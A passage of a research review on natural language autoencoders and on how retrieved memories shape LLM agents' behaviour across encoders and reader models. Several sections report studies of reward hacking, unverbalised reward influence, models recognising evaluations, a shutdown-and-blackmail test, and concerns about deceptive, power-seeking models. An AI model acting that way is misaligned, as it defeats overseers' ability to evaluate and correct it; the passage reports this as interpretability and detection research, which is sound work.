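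More troublingly, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) found that using false descriptions in an NLA's initial training barely lowered its FVE. In this stage, the verbalizer and reconstructor learn from descriptions written by Claude, which sees the text and guesses what a model might be thinking. The paper trained one NLA for the small model Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary guesses and another on deliberately false ones. The first reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68. Another language model judged 7.6 percent of the first NLA's claims plausible, and 0.7 percent of the second's.

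A description can therefore be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be almost entirely false. One likely reason is that descriptions usually end by quoting the token the activation came from, and even the false guesses got that token right. An NLA trained only on this last part of Claude's guesses reached 0.67. The same experimenters cite better figures for Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, where 64 percent of claims about themes and 24 percent of claims about details were judged plausible. Its FVE was lower than theirs, at 0.61, so FVE is a poor guide to whether the descriptions are true.

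NLAs have still led researchers to findings they could confirm independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Anyone with access to the training data can check this finding without trusting the NLA.

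In another test, they gave investigating agents a model that had been secretly trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without seeing the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so what it revealed about the training may have come from its own weights. Its descriptions are just as useful to an auditor, but they are weaker evidence that the activations contained that information.

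All these methods describe the model's state at one point, not the steps between states. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao trained a similar system to describe how the state changes from the start to the end of a model with half a billion parameters. A correct description had to give a plausible account of the model's next token and identify which tokens the computation had made more or less likely. Only 20 of 100 descriptions did both.

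The compute required grows with the length of the text. An NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation at a single layer would take five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer conversations. Training also takes a lot of compute. The main stage for Gemma 3 27B, an open language model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, while Park and colleagues' SAE took a few hours on one consumer card. SAEs for language models take less compute to run than NLAs, so the choice of method accounts for some of this difference.

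### Reading what the model writes

Many generative models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is a kind of evidence that an encoder never provides. If the assistant writes "Dana can't eat peanuts, so I'll use coconut milk instead", anyone can read that reasoning without extra work.

The written reasoning may be incomplete, though. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited an NLA description to indicate a penalty instead, and changed the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers more often, which suggests that the unmentioned reward had influenced its answers. Small changes to the prompt could reverse the behavior, and the researchers couldn't reproduce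 it through the public version of the model.

A generative model's written reasoning sometimes contradicts its answer. In a failure called answer thrashing, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave a wrong answer to a problem, for example 48, even though its written calculations kept arriving at 24, so someone reading the calculations would have expected it to answer 24.

Safety researchers worry especially about models that recognize a test and behave better because of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this in 16 evaluations. They generated NLA descriptions of 50 random tokens from each conversation and flagged the conversation if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5 percent of conversations in ten evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 real coding conversations, both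 about designing evaluations.

In one evaluation, a simulated engineer plans to shut the model down, and the model has an opportunity to blackmail him. The model's writing expressed suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, apparently because the 50 tokens examined from a reply of several thousand rarely included the relevant passage. Even descriptions of neighboring tokens missed the suspicion. The model's text and the NLA's descriptions can't replace each other, and an investigator who has both can check for disagreements between them.

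A researcher could also ask the model afterward whether it thought it was being tested. But the question could lead the model to a conclusion it hadn't reached at the time, and the answer is only useful if the model is honest.

### Why researchers study generative models anyway

The evidence suggests that a generative model's behavior is harder to explain than a similarity score, mainly because there is much more behavior to explain and it can depend on anything earlier in the conversation. The evidence that the network itself is harder to understand is weaker. The SAE comparison doesn't separate the effect of the network from the effect of the kind of vector studied, and researchers have traced some links between ideas in language models that they haven't yet traced in encoders.

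There is a case for studying generative models even if they are harder to interpret. Amodei argues that many of the risks of generative AI are hard to address because nobody can see how the models work. A model might learn to deceive people or seek power, and watching its behavior isn't enough to detect this, because a deceptive model could hide it. In 2025 he thought interpretability would probably become a reliable way to diagnose such problems within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most of them by 2027. He also worried that very powerful models might arrive before interpretability was ready.

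These concerns apply to an encoder only through the memories it helps to retrieve, because it doesn't choose actions or talk to users. The value of explaining an encoder depends on how often those memories determine what the agent does.

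## How much of an agent's behavior does retrieval settle?

To separate the encoder's contribution to an agent's behavior from the language model's, let $q$ be a request, $S$ a list of memories that the search might return, and $a$ an action. For a fixed memory store,

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_S P(S \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, S)$$

The first factor is the probability that the search returns the list $S$. The second is the probability that the reader takes action $a$ when its prompt contains the request and that list. The equation is a standard rule of probability, but applying it to this dispute is a reconstruction. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025) come close to this equation in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, where they write an answer as a function of a frozen language model and a list of retrieved documents.

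The encoder affects only the first factor, which also depends on the contents of the store, the number of memories the search returns, and any query rewriting or reranking. When the search is deterministic, one list of memories has a probability of 1 and the others have 0. The equation then reduces to the reader's response to that list, so any remaining uncertainty about the action comes from the reader.

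### Two readers and a missing note

Suppose a user has told the household assistant to ask before spending more than 50 dollars, and the store contains a note saying so. The user now asks it to order the ingredients for Dana's dinner, which cost 80 dollars. A researcher who fully understands the encoder knows that the search will return the note. But one language model follows the note 90 percent of the time and another only 40 percent. The researcher can't learn this difference from the encoder, so someone has to run the models to find it.

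Retrieval also varies with the wording of a request. Suppose the search returns the note for 80 percent of the ways a user might phrase this order, and without the note each model asks first 10 percent of the time. The first model then asks first with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. An encoder that always retrieved the note would raise these probabilities to 0.90 and 0.40, gains of 16 and 6 percentage points.

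More generally, let $r$ be the probability of retrieving the note, and let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the probabilities of the action with and without it. If the rest of the list makes no difference,

$$P(a \mid q) = p_0 + r\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

A change in retrieval therefore affects the action in proportion to $p_1 - p_0$, the difference the note makes to the reader. If that difference is zero, even a perfect explanation of the encoder does not help explain the action.

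The opposite case is a memory that the search never returns. The user asks, "What should I make on Saturday?" Dana is coming on Saturday, but the request doesn't name her, and the search returns notes about the weekend and the oven. Since $r = 0$, it makes no difference how reliably either model would have followed the note about her peanut allergy. The allergy was missing from the assistant's context because the encoder didn't place that note close enough to the request. A careful model's reply might still include a question about guests' allergies.

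### Relevant texts and useful texts

Developers usually train encoders to find *relevant* texts, those that match the topic or need expressed in a query. But an agent needs texts with *utility*, which is how much a text improves a particular reader's result. A note that peanuts are legumes is relevant to a question about peanuts, but it has no utility for a model that has already learned this.

Tian and colleagues measure utility as a relative change. If $Q(S)$ is the quality of an answer written with the retrieved texts and $Q(\varnothing)$ its quality without them,

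$$U(S) = \frac{Q(S) - Q(\varnothing)}{Q(\varnothing)}$$

An answer's score is its highest similarity to any of the passages that people had judged relevant to the question. An improvement in score from 0.60 to 0.66 is a utility of 0.10, and a negative utility means that the texts made the answer worse.

They measured relevance with normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a common score for rankings. In its simplest form, nDCG adds $1/\log_2(i+1)$ for each relevant text at position $i$, then divides the total by the best possible total. If a query has two relevant texts and the search ranks them first and third, the total is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 out of a possible 1.63, for an nDCG of 0.92.

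Tian and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the reader and ran their main test on 97 web-search questions with thorough human judgments of relevance. They found a small positive correlation between relevance and utility, which shrank as they put more passages in the prompt. They also found that some highly relevant sets of passages gave little or no benefit, but found no evidence of large gains from passages of low relevance.

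Better retrieval still helped on average. On a larger set of 6,980 questions, the average utility was 0.062 for five passages chosen by keyword matching and 0.094 for five chosen by MonoT5, a cross-encoder that reranks the keyword results. On the smaller sets, passages that people had judged irrelevant had a utility of about zero. The two findings are compatible because the correlation is measured across questions, and the benefit for each question also depends on how much the model already knew. Those differences largely cancel out when two search methods are compared on the same questions.

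MonoT5 mostly did as well as a hypothetical ranker that returned only relevant passages, so there may be little to gain from improving relevance beyond a certain point. The study didn't test an embedding search, so it supports the general claim that retrieval matters but not claims about encoders specifically.

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More for RAG*, argue that relevance is a poor guide to answer quality. They had a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answer 2,724 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real web searches. For each question, they retrieved five candidate passages by keyword search and used seven methods to order or filter them. They measured answer quality with F1, a score for the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer.

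They report a weak correlation between nDCG and F1 when the reader received one passage, and a negative correlation when it could receive five. The table shows Spearman correlations calculated from their published averages. A value of 1 means both measures rank the methods in the same order, and −1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

| Methods compared | One passage | Up to five passages |
|---|---|---|
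| All seven | 0.11 | −0.54 |
| The five that never drop a passage | 0.90 | −0.30 |

In the second row, however, among methods that always pass on a full set, better ranking went with better answers when only one passage reached the reader. When five passages reached it, these methods only reordered the same five. Their F1 scores all lay between 0.230 and 0.233, so the −0.30 probably reflects chance.

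The mismatch comes from two versions of Song and colleagues' method, which drops passages that don't help the reader model. The stricter version had the lowest nDCG, 0.046, and the highest F1, 0.268. It cut the average prompt on the full test set from 835 tokens to 168, so the reader model probably received many questions with no passage and answered them from its *parametric knowledge*, what it can answer from its weights alone. No method had an nDCG much above 0.10, which suggests that the search seldom found a passage labelled relevant. When a search mostly fails, returning no passages can be better than returning the top-ranked ones.

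To decide which passages to drop, Song and colleagues run the reader with and without each one and compare how uncertain it is about the next token, averaged over the start of its answer. If $u$ is this uncertainty, the information gain from a passage $d$ is

$$\text{gain}(d) = u(q) - u(q, d)$$

The stricter version kept only passages with a gain of at least 0.05. It raised average F1 from 0.288 to 0.322 across five sets of questions, while sorting passages by gain without dropping any left F1 at 0.288. Gain only approximates utility, because a passage can make a model more certain of a wrong answer. Even this approximation requires running the model, because the passage's embedding doesn't encode what the model already knew.

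An encoder can nevertheless learn something about which passages are useful to a reader. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused Annotation*, had language models pick relevant passages for nearly 500,000 queries and then select the ones that would help answer the query. Qwen-2.5-32B, one of the models, picked on average 6.2 relevant passages per query but only 2.9 useful ones. Encoders trained on the useful passages beat encoders trained on human labels when tested on unfamiliar collections, though they did slightly worse on the collection used for training. A frozen encoder can therefore carry a general estimate of utility, but that estimate comes from the model that labelled the training data, and a different reader may need different passages.

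### When a reader disregards its memories

Researchers can estimate $p_1 - p_0$ by tampering with an agent's memories and checking whether its behavior changes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, did this with four agent frameworks in nine environments, including simulated households, websites and question sets. The agents used two kinds of memory: raw experience, which is a step-by-step record of an earlier task, and condensed experience, which is a short lesson that a language model drew from such records.

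Researchers emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied the lessons, garbled them, replaced them with irrelevant advice or filled them with meaningless symbols. Changing the raw records usually lowered performance substantially, but changing the lessons often made hardly any difference.

The more detailed records next to the lessons could have overshadowed them, so Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, an agent that stores only lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, removing the lessons lowered success on all four kinds of web task, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols had little effect and sometimes improved the results slightly. The agent evidently benefited from having some text in that place, regardless of its content. Explaining exactly why the search chose one lesson over another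 would therefore explain very little about this agent's success.

Some tasks didn't depend on either kind of memory. On 100 questions that required combining several facts, an agent using Qwen3-32B answered 62 correctly with its memories intact and between 63 and 65 after each kind of tampering. On a second set of 100, its score fell from 48 to between 43 and 47. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the knowledge in the model's weights was enough to answer many of these questions.

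Lessons can change an agent's behavior in ways these averages may not show, because a helpful change in one task may offset a harmful one in another. Zhao and colleagues examined web tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. In some, the lesson had led the agent to pursue a different goal. In others, the agent relied on an outdated assumption about the page or stopped before checking its work. Most of the reported results are also success rates, which don't show whether an agent took different steps and still succeeded.

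The memories in these experiments are mostly about how to do a task, which a capable model can often work out for itself. The note about Dana is different, because a model could not have learned about her allergy in training. $p_1 - p_0$ would probably be larger for personal facts like this.

### When retrieval decides the outcome

Yuan and colleagues tested this kind of fact using LoCoMo, which has 1,540 questions about what speakers said in ten long conversations. A model without access to the conversations has little basis for answering the questions.

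One study tested three ways of writing memories in combination with three ways of searching them. Averaged over the writing methods, the agent answered 57.1 percent of questions correctly with keyword matching, 73.4 percent with cosine similarity, and 77.2 percent with hybrid search. Depending on the combination, retrieval failures affected 11 to 46 percent of all questions, and utilization failures only 4 to 8 percent. With raw chunks and cosine similarity, about 71 percent of the errors were retrieval failures.

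In that same set-up, the reader answered 77.9 percent of the questions correctly even though only about a quarter of the memories in its prompt were relevant. Across the nine combinations, the share of relevant memories had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to explain an agent through its retrieval, since finding the right memory was usually enough.

The encoder's contribution is less clear. All nine combinations used the same reader, and every embedding search used the same encoder, so the study shows that the search method matters but does not compare encoders. The best method's advantage came partly from a language model that reranked the results. Some retrieval failures may also have occurred because the stored texts left out the necessary detail, which no encoder could have supplied. And nine averages can correlate almost perfectly even if relevance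 is a poor predictor of whether any one question is answered correctly.

A second piece of evidence concerns how closely agents imitate what they retrieve. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies three agents that save past tasks with their solutions. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, and retrieves four past tasks using text embeddings. AgentDriver plans a car's path from one past case with a similar driving situation. CIC-IoT Agent identifies network attacks from three past cases with similar traffic. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the language model.

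The more similar the current task was to a retrieved one, the more similar the agent's output was to the stored solution. Xiong and colleagues call this *experience-following*, and saw the same pattern when they ran AgentDriver with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. If the pattern holds generally, researchers could use the encoder's similarity scores both to tell which memory the search will return and to help predict the second factor, how strongly that memory will influence the agent.

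The correlation alone doesn't establish this. Similar tasks tend to have similar correct solutions, so a competent agent would show the same pattern without imitating anything. The plots show running averages, which rise and fall together more smoothly than individual tasks do. For AgentDriver, the paper's appendix describes output similarity as a comparison with the correct path rather than the retrieved one, which would make it a measure of accuracy. Only EHRAgent searched by text embeddings.

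A different experiment gives better evidence that retrieved examples influence behavior. Xiong and colleagues had AgentDriver retrieve the same cases as before but replaced the agent's own earlier solutions with the correct paths. Performance improved at once, so errors in the stored solutions had been affecting new decisions. When the agent saved all its attempts, or used a language model to decide which to save, the performance gap between using its own solutions and using the correct paths widened over time, because each flawed solution could become the example for another.

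The three agents also ran with different rules for what to save. The table gives the percentage of tasks each completed successfully.

| What the agent added to its memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing after the initial records | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

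EHRAgent succeeded three times as often with the strictest rule as it did when it saved everything, with the same encoder and language model. Agents in ordinary use rarely have the correct answer to check against, so the last row is close to a best case.

Similarity also failed to identify some bad examples, which matched new tasks well but didn't lead to similar outputs. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that had repeatedly preceded poor results, which raised EHRAgent's success rate from 38.9 to 42.7 percent. They could find these records only by tracking what the agent did after retrieving them.

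These results fit those of Zhao and colleagues. The agents that followed their memories closely had retrieved complete records of past tasks, and tampering with that kind of memory changed behavior. An explanation of retrieval should therefore account for more of an agent's behavior when the store holds detailed records, or facts the model can't have learned in training, than when it holds general advice.

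### What the writer contributes

The two-factor equation treats the store as fixed, but a language model usually writes it. If $H$ is the history of what the agent has seen and done, and $M$ is a store that the writer might produce from it, the equation becomes

$$P(a \mid q, H) = \sum_M P(M \mid H) \sum_S P(S \mid q, M)\, P(a \mid q, S)$$

The writer determines the new factor, $P(M \mid H)$. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments with cosine similarity, accuracy ranged from 70.1 percent when the writer stored summaries to 77.9 percent when it stored raw chunks.

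The damage can grow when a model keeps rewriting its notes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles it had solved without any memory. The model was given the correct solutions and turned them into general lessons, revising the lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved 52.6 percent of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it solved every puzzle.

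The researchers put the whole memory into the prompt, so there was no retrieval step that could have failed. The model reading the memory had also shown that it could solve the puzzles. The problem began when the memory was written, although a model that trusted the memory less would have lost less accuracy. An automated search for better prompts recovered part of the loss by telling the model to distrust its memory. Prompt length was not the cause, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four percentage points.

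Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved guarantees a perfect starting score, which makes the drop look larger. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one round of lessons and 38.5 percent after ten. The model had solved all 33 puzzles at least once without memory, but after ten rounds it failed 13 of them in every run.

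They identify three causes: the writer grouped together experiences that had little in common, left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, and drew lessons that were too specific when the examples were all alike. In the household assistant's store, a writer might merge "Dana cannot eat peanuts" with a note about another guest's diet to produce "Some guests avoid certain foods". Even if the encoder retrieved this note for the right question and the reader followed it, Dana could still be served peanuts.

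Stronger models had the problem too. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent full control over its own memory and measured its accuracy on 50 new puzzles as it gained experience.

| Language model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

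All four models benefited from memory at first but later lost much or all of the benefit, though Claude Sonnet 5 still did better than it had without memory.

To find out which part of the rewriting hurt performance, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do. It reached 43.2 percent when it could edit old lessons, 64.0 percent when it could only add and delete them, and 70.0 percent when it could only add lessons and couldn't see the earlier ones. Keeping the original solutions and writing no lessons gave the best result, 76.6 percent.

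The lessons are plain text, so a reader can find this kind of fault without interpreting the internals of any network. But the reader would need the original record to notice that a lesson had lost an important condition, and a system that overwrites its records may no longer have that record.

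## Does the same memory affect different language models differently?

The two models in the 80-dollar example, which followed the same note 90 and 40 percent of the time, were imaginary. Experiments with real models have found both wider gaps and gaps too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the variation seems to come from what the search returns, since models agree most closely when their prompt contains a clear answer.

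A clean test would vary only the language model and keep the text and instructions the same. Most experiments also change something else, so the model's effect has to be separated from the effects of those other changes.

### An irrelevant document

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, used one frozen encoder, Contriever, to find 20 documents for each of 800 questions, 200 from each of four collections. GPT-5 labelled a document *relevant* if it contained or supported the answer, and *distracting* if it resembled the question but didn't help answer it. For the question of who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967, the relevant document names Jimi Hendrix, while the distracting one discusses the festival without mentioning him. Yeh and Li took *random* documents from the search results for other questions.

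The tests used two versions of Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. The *base* version was trained only to continue text, while the *instruction-tuned* version was then trained to follow requests. The table gives percentages for trivia questions that Gemma could answer without any document.

| Document in the prompt | Base: correct | Base: abstained | Tuned: correct | Tuned: abstained |
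|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 92.4 | 3.4 | 90.4 | 3.1 |
| Distracting | 79.5 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 61.8 |
| Random | 89.4 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 97.6 |

The two versions do almost equally well with a relevant document. With a random one, the base version still answers from its own knowledge, while the tuned version nearly always declines to answer. Retrieving a relevant document instead of a random one would therefore raise the base version's accuracy by 3 points and the tuned version's by almost 89.

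The prompt could explain much of this. Yeh and Li's formula for an answer includes an instruction to the model, but their appendix prints the instructions for grading answers and labelling documents and not this one. If it told the model to answer from the document, the tuned version was following the instruction, which the base version had not been trained to do. The grading instruction is some evidence for this, since its example of abstaining is a reply that the document lacks the necessary information. One sentence permitting the model to use its own knowledge might close most of the gap. The result is good evidence about a model together with its prompt, but weaker evidence about the model alone.

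Comparing tuned models with one another reduces this problem if Yeh and Li gave them all the same instruction. The next table shows the rounded percentage of correct answers on trivia questions that each model could answer unaided.

| In the prompt | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 4 17B | Qwen3-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relevant document | 90 | 90 | 94 |
| One relevant, three distracting | 83 | 84 | 86 |
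| One relevant, three random | 88 | 91 | 94 |
| One distracting document | 8 | 35 | 49 |
| One random document | 2 | 39 | 34 |

When the prompt includes a relevant document, the three models score within about six points of each other, even if three useless documents surround it. Without a relevant document, the gap between the best and worst model grows to about 40 points. An agent developer who tested these models only on successful searches might think they are interchangeable.

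Tuning also has benefits. On 50 trivia questions that Gemma couldn't answer alone, the tuned version answered correctly 65.2 percent of the time when given a relevant document, compared with 52.5 percent for the base version. When given a random document, the base version gave a wrong answer 65.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.9 percent for the tuned version. The tuned version relies more heavily on what the search returns, which can help or hurt. If a search misses the note about peanuts, an assistant that says it has no information about Dana's diet is safer than one that guesses.

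### Lessons from a larger model

Yeh and Li's documents contain facts. An agent's memory may instead hold advice on how to do a task, which helps a language model only if the model can carry it out.

In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B solve practice problems in mathematics and programming. They extracted general lessons from its solutions and gave the lessons to the same model and two smaller ones. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after receiving the lessons.

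| Test | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (varied mathematics) | 63.8 → 69.6 | 52.2 → 50.6 | 27.4 → 18.8 |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 93.0 → 93.2 | 85.4 → 86.6 | 73.0 → 56.6 |
| MBPP (basic Python tasks) | 58.0 → 60.3 | 47.9 → 48.6 | 37.0 → 35.8 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 68.3 → 79.3 | 42.7 → 34.1 | 29.3 → 34.1 |

On all four tests, the lessons helped the model whose solutions they came from. The 7-billion-parameter model lost accuracy on two tests and gained slightly on the other two, while Llama lost accuracy on three and gained on one. Chang and colleagues conclude that such lessons mix useful knowledge with the habits of the model that solved the problems.

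Several of these changes could easily be chance. The smaller Qwen model's drop on MATH500 was eight problems out of 500. Its drop on HumanEval was 14 problems out of 164, and its score there without any memory had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three runs. Llama's drop on GSM8K is too large to dismiss as chance. But Llama also lost 9.8 points on that test when given lessons from its own solutions, so it may have trouble with added advice from any model.

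In this experiment, a language model assigned each problem to a category, and a form of keyword matching called TF-IDF, rather than an encoder, picked lessons from that category. Chang and colleagues don't establish that every reader received the same lessons for the same problem, so some of the difference between readers could come from the selection.

Their own method, MemCollab, has two models attempt the same problem, and then a language model compares the attempts and writes lessons on what to do and what to avoid. These lessons help both Qwen models on all four tests. With lessons from comparing the two Qwen models, the smaller one, with 7 billion parameters, rose to 67.0 percent on MATH500 and 74.4 percent on HumanEval, and the larger one rose to 73.8 and 86.6 percent. The smaller model did nearly as well on HumanEval, at 73.3 percent, with lessons from comparing its own attempts.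 Most of that gain may therefore come from contrasting better and worse attempts, and the second model may add little.

Models don't always do best with their own notes. Chang and colleagues kept the pairs of attempts the same and changed only which model wrote the lessons. The smaller Qwen model scored 74.4 percent on HumanEval with lessons written by the larger model, 65.9 percent with its own, and 63.4 percent with Llama's. A smaller model can evidently use a larger model's lessons when they address mistakes the smaller model tends to make.

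Memories may also transfer better when they are worded more generally. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents memories from other kinds of programming task, retrieved by embedding similarity. Across six tests, GPT-5-mini succeeded on 52.3 percent of tasks without memory, 53.4 percent with full records of earlier commands and 56.0 percent with short general insights. They also report that memories can transfer between models, but their main comparison seems to give each model insights from its own past work. General wording can't be enough by itself, because the lessons that failed to help Chang and colleagues' smaller models were also general.

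### Separating the writer from the reader

If a memory works poorly in a new model, the cause could be what the old model wrote or how the new model reads it. In *Rosetta Memory*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study of each possibility, using questions that require combining several facts.

To study how models write memories, Yang and colleagues gave up to seven models the same question and all but the last of the facts needed to answer it. Each model wrote a short memory entry to supply the missing fact. The reader was always GPT-5.4-mini, which answered the question from the known facts and one entry at a time. The researchers counted a mismatch whenever at least two answers to a question differed.

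In the reading experiment, GPT-5.4-mini rewrote a correct memory in four ways that were supposed to preserve its meaning. Six models then answered the question from each acceptable version. The table gives the percentage of questions with a mismatch.

| Question collection | Two writers | Seven writers | Reworded memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.8 | 65.0 | 30.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 35.3 | 64.7 | 20.8 |
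| MuSiQue | 52.0 | 64.0 | 71.3 |

Yang and colleagues present the rise from two writers to seven as growing disagreement, but their counting rule guarantees that the rate can't fall. Once two answers to a question differ, adding more writers can't undo the mismatch. Suppose that each entry leads to the usual answer with probability $s$, independently of the others, and otherwise to a different one. The mismatch rate for $k$ writers is then

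$$1 - s^k$$

For HotpotQA, a rate of 38.8 percent with two writers implies that $s$ is about 0.78. With seven writers the rate would be $1 - 0.78^7$, or about 82 percent. The observed 65.0 percent is lower, so the writers did not diverge more as the group grew.

The pilot also has no baseline for how much an entry varies when the same model writes it twice, so some of the mismatches may come from random variation rather than from changing the writer. And because the writers had to supply a missing fact, a model that had learned the fact could write a better entry than one that hadn't, even if both had the same style.

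The reading test changes the wording as well as the reader, so it doesn't isolate differences between readers. Its filter accepted new versions that kept as little as a quarter of the original's key terms, so some may have lost a fact that the reader needed. The result still shows that wording can matter a great deal.

A later experiment in the same paper does isolate them. Seven models each wrote notes on the passages retrieved for 34 questions, without stating the answers. Each model then answered the questions from its own notes and from every other model's. When models used their own notes, the average F1 score for word overlap was 13.7 points higher on HotpotQA and 25.9 points higher on 2WikiMultihopQA. Thirty-four questions is a small sample, but advantages this large in both collections are hard to attribute to chance alone.

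Yang and colleagues propose rewriting the notes for each model that will read them. Their system, also called Rosetta Memory, uses two small language models with a profile of the model that wrote a memory or will read it. In one example, the question is which of two films has the younger director, and the memory gives the directors' birth years as 1965 and 1966. For a small GPT model, the system produces a terse list and an instruction to pick the younger director's film. For a Claude model that reasons before answering, it lists the steps of the comparison and adds a warning not to use outside facts.

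In the seven-model experiment, this rewriting eliminated the advantage of reading one's own notes. It also did more than translate between models. If the published averages cover all 49 pairs of writer and reader, models scored about 41 on HotpotQA with their own original notes and about 28 with another model's. After rewriting, the average for all pairs was 57.3. Another model's notes therefore worked better after rewriting than a model's own notes did before it, which suggests that the original notes were poor even for the models that wrote them.

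The profiles appear to matter. In the paper's main test on HotpotQA, replacing them all with one shared profile lowered F1 from 65.8 to 46.0. A simple running record of the evidence, with no rewriting, scored 53.1, so rewriting in a single style apparently worked worse for these readers than not rewriting at all.

### Four readers with the same store

Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, got a very different result with their memory system, SoMem. In SoMem, a language model organizes what it learns into linked documents, one per topic, and every summary has a link to the conversation it came from. Three models each built a store from the long conversations in LoCoMo, the test Yuan and colleagues also used. Fu and colleagues then froze each store and had four models answer the same 1,540 questions from it. The last row and column of the table are averages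 of the published percentages.

| Model that wrote the store | Read by GPT-5.6 Luna | Read by Gemini 3 Flash | Read by DeepSeek V4 Flash | Read by Qwen 3.8 Flash | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.34 | 92.79 | 93.18 | 93.25 | 92.89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.95 | 91.17 | 93.12 | 91.23 | 91.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.01 | 92.86 | 92.73 | 90.13 | 91.93 |
| Mean | 92.10 | 92.27 | 93.01 | 91.54 | 92.23 |

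The reader means span 1.5 points and the writer means 1.0. For a score near 92 percent on 1,540 questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{1540}} \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 points. Four equally good readers with independent errors of this size would typically have a gap of about 1.4 points between the highest and lowest score. On the store that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote, the gap is only 0.9 points, so there is no sign of a real difference. It is 2.0 points on Gemini's store and 2.7 on DeepSeek's, which chance alone explains less easily. The calculation is rough, because all the readers answered the same questions and the questions come from only ten conversations.

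Most of the larger gaps involve Qwen 3.8 Flash. It scores highest of the four readers on GPT-5.6 Luna's store and lowest on DeepSeek's, and its two scores differ by 3.1 points. So a ranking of readers on one store may not hold on another, even when the average differences are small.

The table can also be used to check whether models read their own notes best. If the effects of writer and reader simply added up, GPT-5.6 Luna would score 92.89 + 92.10 − 92.23 = 92.76 percent when reading its own store. It scored 92.34. On their own stores, Gemini falls 0.7 points short of its expected score and DeepSeek matches its expected score almost exactly. None of them gains from having written the memory, whereas Yang and colleagues found advantages of 13.7 and 25.9 points.

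One likely reason is that SoMem's readers can recover from an unhelpful note by choosing their own searches, opening more documents, and following links back to the original conversation. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a reader had only the note, and the note's writer had instructions to leave out the answer.

This freedom is also a confound, because Fu and colleagues held the store fixed but not the text each model read. Two models could therefore get similar scores after reading quite different passages. In separate runs, DeepSeek averaged 7.4 model calls per question and GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 5.2. A model that gets less out of each passage might make up for it by searching more. The table shows that these four models can use the same store about equally well, but not that the same retrieved memory affects them equally.

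Repeated searching greatly improves accuracy on this test. On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 52 percent correctly when given the results of one embedding search of the original conversations, and 94 percent with SoMem. Explaining the encoder would account for much less of the outcome when the language model can rephrase a failed query or switch to keyword matching.

Lenient grading may also hide some differences. The grading model, GPT-4o-mini, was told to be generous and accept an answer that touched on the same topic as the reference. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests with much longer conversations, the pass rate was 69 percent when GPT-4o-mini graded the answers and 84 percent when GPT-6 Sol did. The choice of grader can evidently matter far more than any difference between readers in the table.

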